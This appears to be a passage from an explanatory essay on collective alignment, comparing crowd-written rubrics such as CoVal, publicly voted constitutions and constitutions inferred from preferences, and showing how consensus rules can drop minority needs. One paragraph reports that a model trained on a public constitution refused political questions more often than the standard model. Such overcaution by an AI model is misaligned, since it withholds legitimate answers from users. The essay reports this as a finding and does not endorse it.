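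OpenAI arguably had good reason to overrule participants on political targeting, because they judged one conversation at a time. A tailored message that seems harmless on its own could be harmful if a campaign sent a different version to every voter. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits using individualised campaign messages this way. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again. It didn't check the final wording of its proposals with them either.

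### Rubrics written by the crowd

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same OpenAI study. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from -10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

The researchers released a full version and a short one. In the full version, the weight of a criterion is:

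average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10 has the same weight, because nobody else had the chance to see it and disagree. If half of the raters rate a criterion +8 and the other half rate it -8, its weight is zero, even though everyone felt strongly about it.

The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version calls for an explanation of the Islamic context, and another rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version omits both but includes a suggestion to use simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among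 participants.

The researchers tested the rubrics on new answers to 140 prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Both groups preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of pairs, so they predicted the group's view better than individual preferences. A language model had rewritten one of the three answers to each prompt to meet more of the criteria, so the test partly measures whether people liked those rewrites.

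### Stated and inferred requirements

The table compares the two routes, using Inverse Constitutional AI as the example of inference and Collective Constitutional AI as the example of a public vote.

| Question | Inferred from choices | Proposed and voted on |
|---|---|---|
| What do people provide? | Choices between answers | Statements and votes |
| Does the developer know their reasons? | No, a language model guesses | The rule is explicit, but votes come without reasons |
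| Can it cover rare but serious cases? | Only if they appear in enough pairs | Yes, if someone thinks of them |
| Does it show how people weigh conflicting requirements? | Each choice does, but the final list may not | No |
| What tends to drop out? | Narrow requirements and those the majority votes against | Statements that either opinion group dislikes |
| What does the developer control? | Raters, prompts, answers and filters | Participants, example statements, moderation, cutoff and wording |

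People may support a principle but dislike the answers it leads to. The public constitution included impartiality as a principle, and the model trained on it declined to answer political questions more often than the standard model did. This made its answers two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's participants tended to reject answers that withheld an opinion. But these were different people, and they also tended to reject definite opinions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it shows why a vote for impartiality doesn't settle how an assistant should answer a political question.

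Agreement on Polis may be misleading for the same reason. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each statement split the voters, and the median statement was about as divisive as one with 87.5% in favour and 12.5% against. They take this as evidence of common ground that could transcend partisan divides. But they also recognise that people can agree on general wording and still disagree about particular answers. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate.

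A vote also doesn't settle what to do when two approved principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left those decisions to the model. Clifford and colleagues found that an LLM judge and a majority vote often chose different answers given the same list of principles. A public vote on the list wouldn't prevent this, so the public would not have approved the decisions that follow from it.

### What consensus does to a minority

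*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, praises written constitutions because the public can understand and debate them more easily than crowdworkers' choices. It describes the collective process as a kind of majority rule, but group-aware consensus is stricter than an ordinary majority. In the college example, suppose the 20 students who need financial aid form one opinion group and the other 80 form another. A rule to leave out aid would score close to zero, because all 20 would vote against it. Group-aware consensus therefore protects them better than the filter in Inverse Constitutional AI, which would adopt the rule.

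Even if all 20 students supported a requirement to mention aid, it would still need the support of about 72% of the other group to reach the cutoff that Huang and colleagues used. Because each group can block a requirement but needs support from the other to add one, statements that nobody minds have the best chance of being added.

The protection also depends on Polis placing the minority in a group of its own. If only 10% of students needed aid and their other votes resembled everyone else's, Polis might divide them evenly between the two groups. With support from 90% of each group, a rule to leave out aid could then score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass, even though every student who needed aid had voted against it.

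Bell and colleagues tried to protect less common views when they built a constitution from people's reasons and stated values. They grouped the values with a clustering method designed to represent different sets of values fairly. However, they then ranked the resulting principles by how close each was to the centre of the embeddings, a rough measure of consensus. An unusual value could therefore be included in the first step but ranked low in the second.

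### Putting extracted requirements to a vote

A developer could combine the two routes by extracting requirements from choices, then asking a representative sample of the public to accept, amend or reject each one. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. OpenAI derived proposals from people's rankings but didn't ask those people to approve the proposals. Bell and colleagues asked people to compare whole constitutions, so participants couldn't reject individual requirements. In CoVal, people rated individual criteria, but nobody else voted on the criteria that participants wrote themselves.

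Proposals for continuing public involvement go further than the experiments. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for revising a constitution over time, drawing on political theory and citizen science, but presents it as a way to start discussion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback methods such as collective alignment. But few people could judge a long, complex constitution by voting on one sentence at a time. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Anthropic's January 2026 constitution as about 80 pages long and based on reasoning about ethics instead of prohibitions.

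In the college example, extraction would produce the requirement "prefer the answer that leaves out aid". Some of the 80 students who chose B might reject this once they saw it written as a rule for everyone, and someone could amend it to "mention aid briefly unless the student says they don't need it". Voters would then correct a requirement that described the choices accurately but served some students badly.

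Participants could also approve a requirement that is too vague to help. Nearly everyone would accept "keep the answer relevant to the question", but an LLM judge might use that requirement to prefer the answer without aid. Participants would need to see the pairs of answers that each requirement would decide, along with the judge's verdicts. A developer could test whether these examples affect support by showing them to only half of the participants. If support were lower in that half, a vote on the wording alone would overstate public support for how the assistant would behave.

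Participants would also need to be able to add requirements, as they could on Polis. Otherwise, if no answer in the preference data had mentioned financial aid, nobody could vote on whether answers should mention it.
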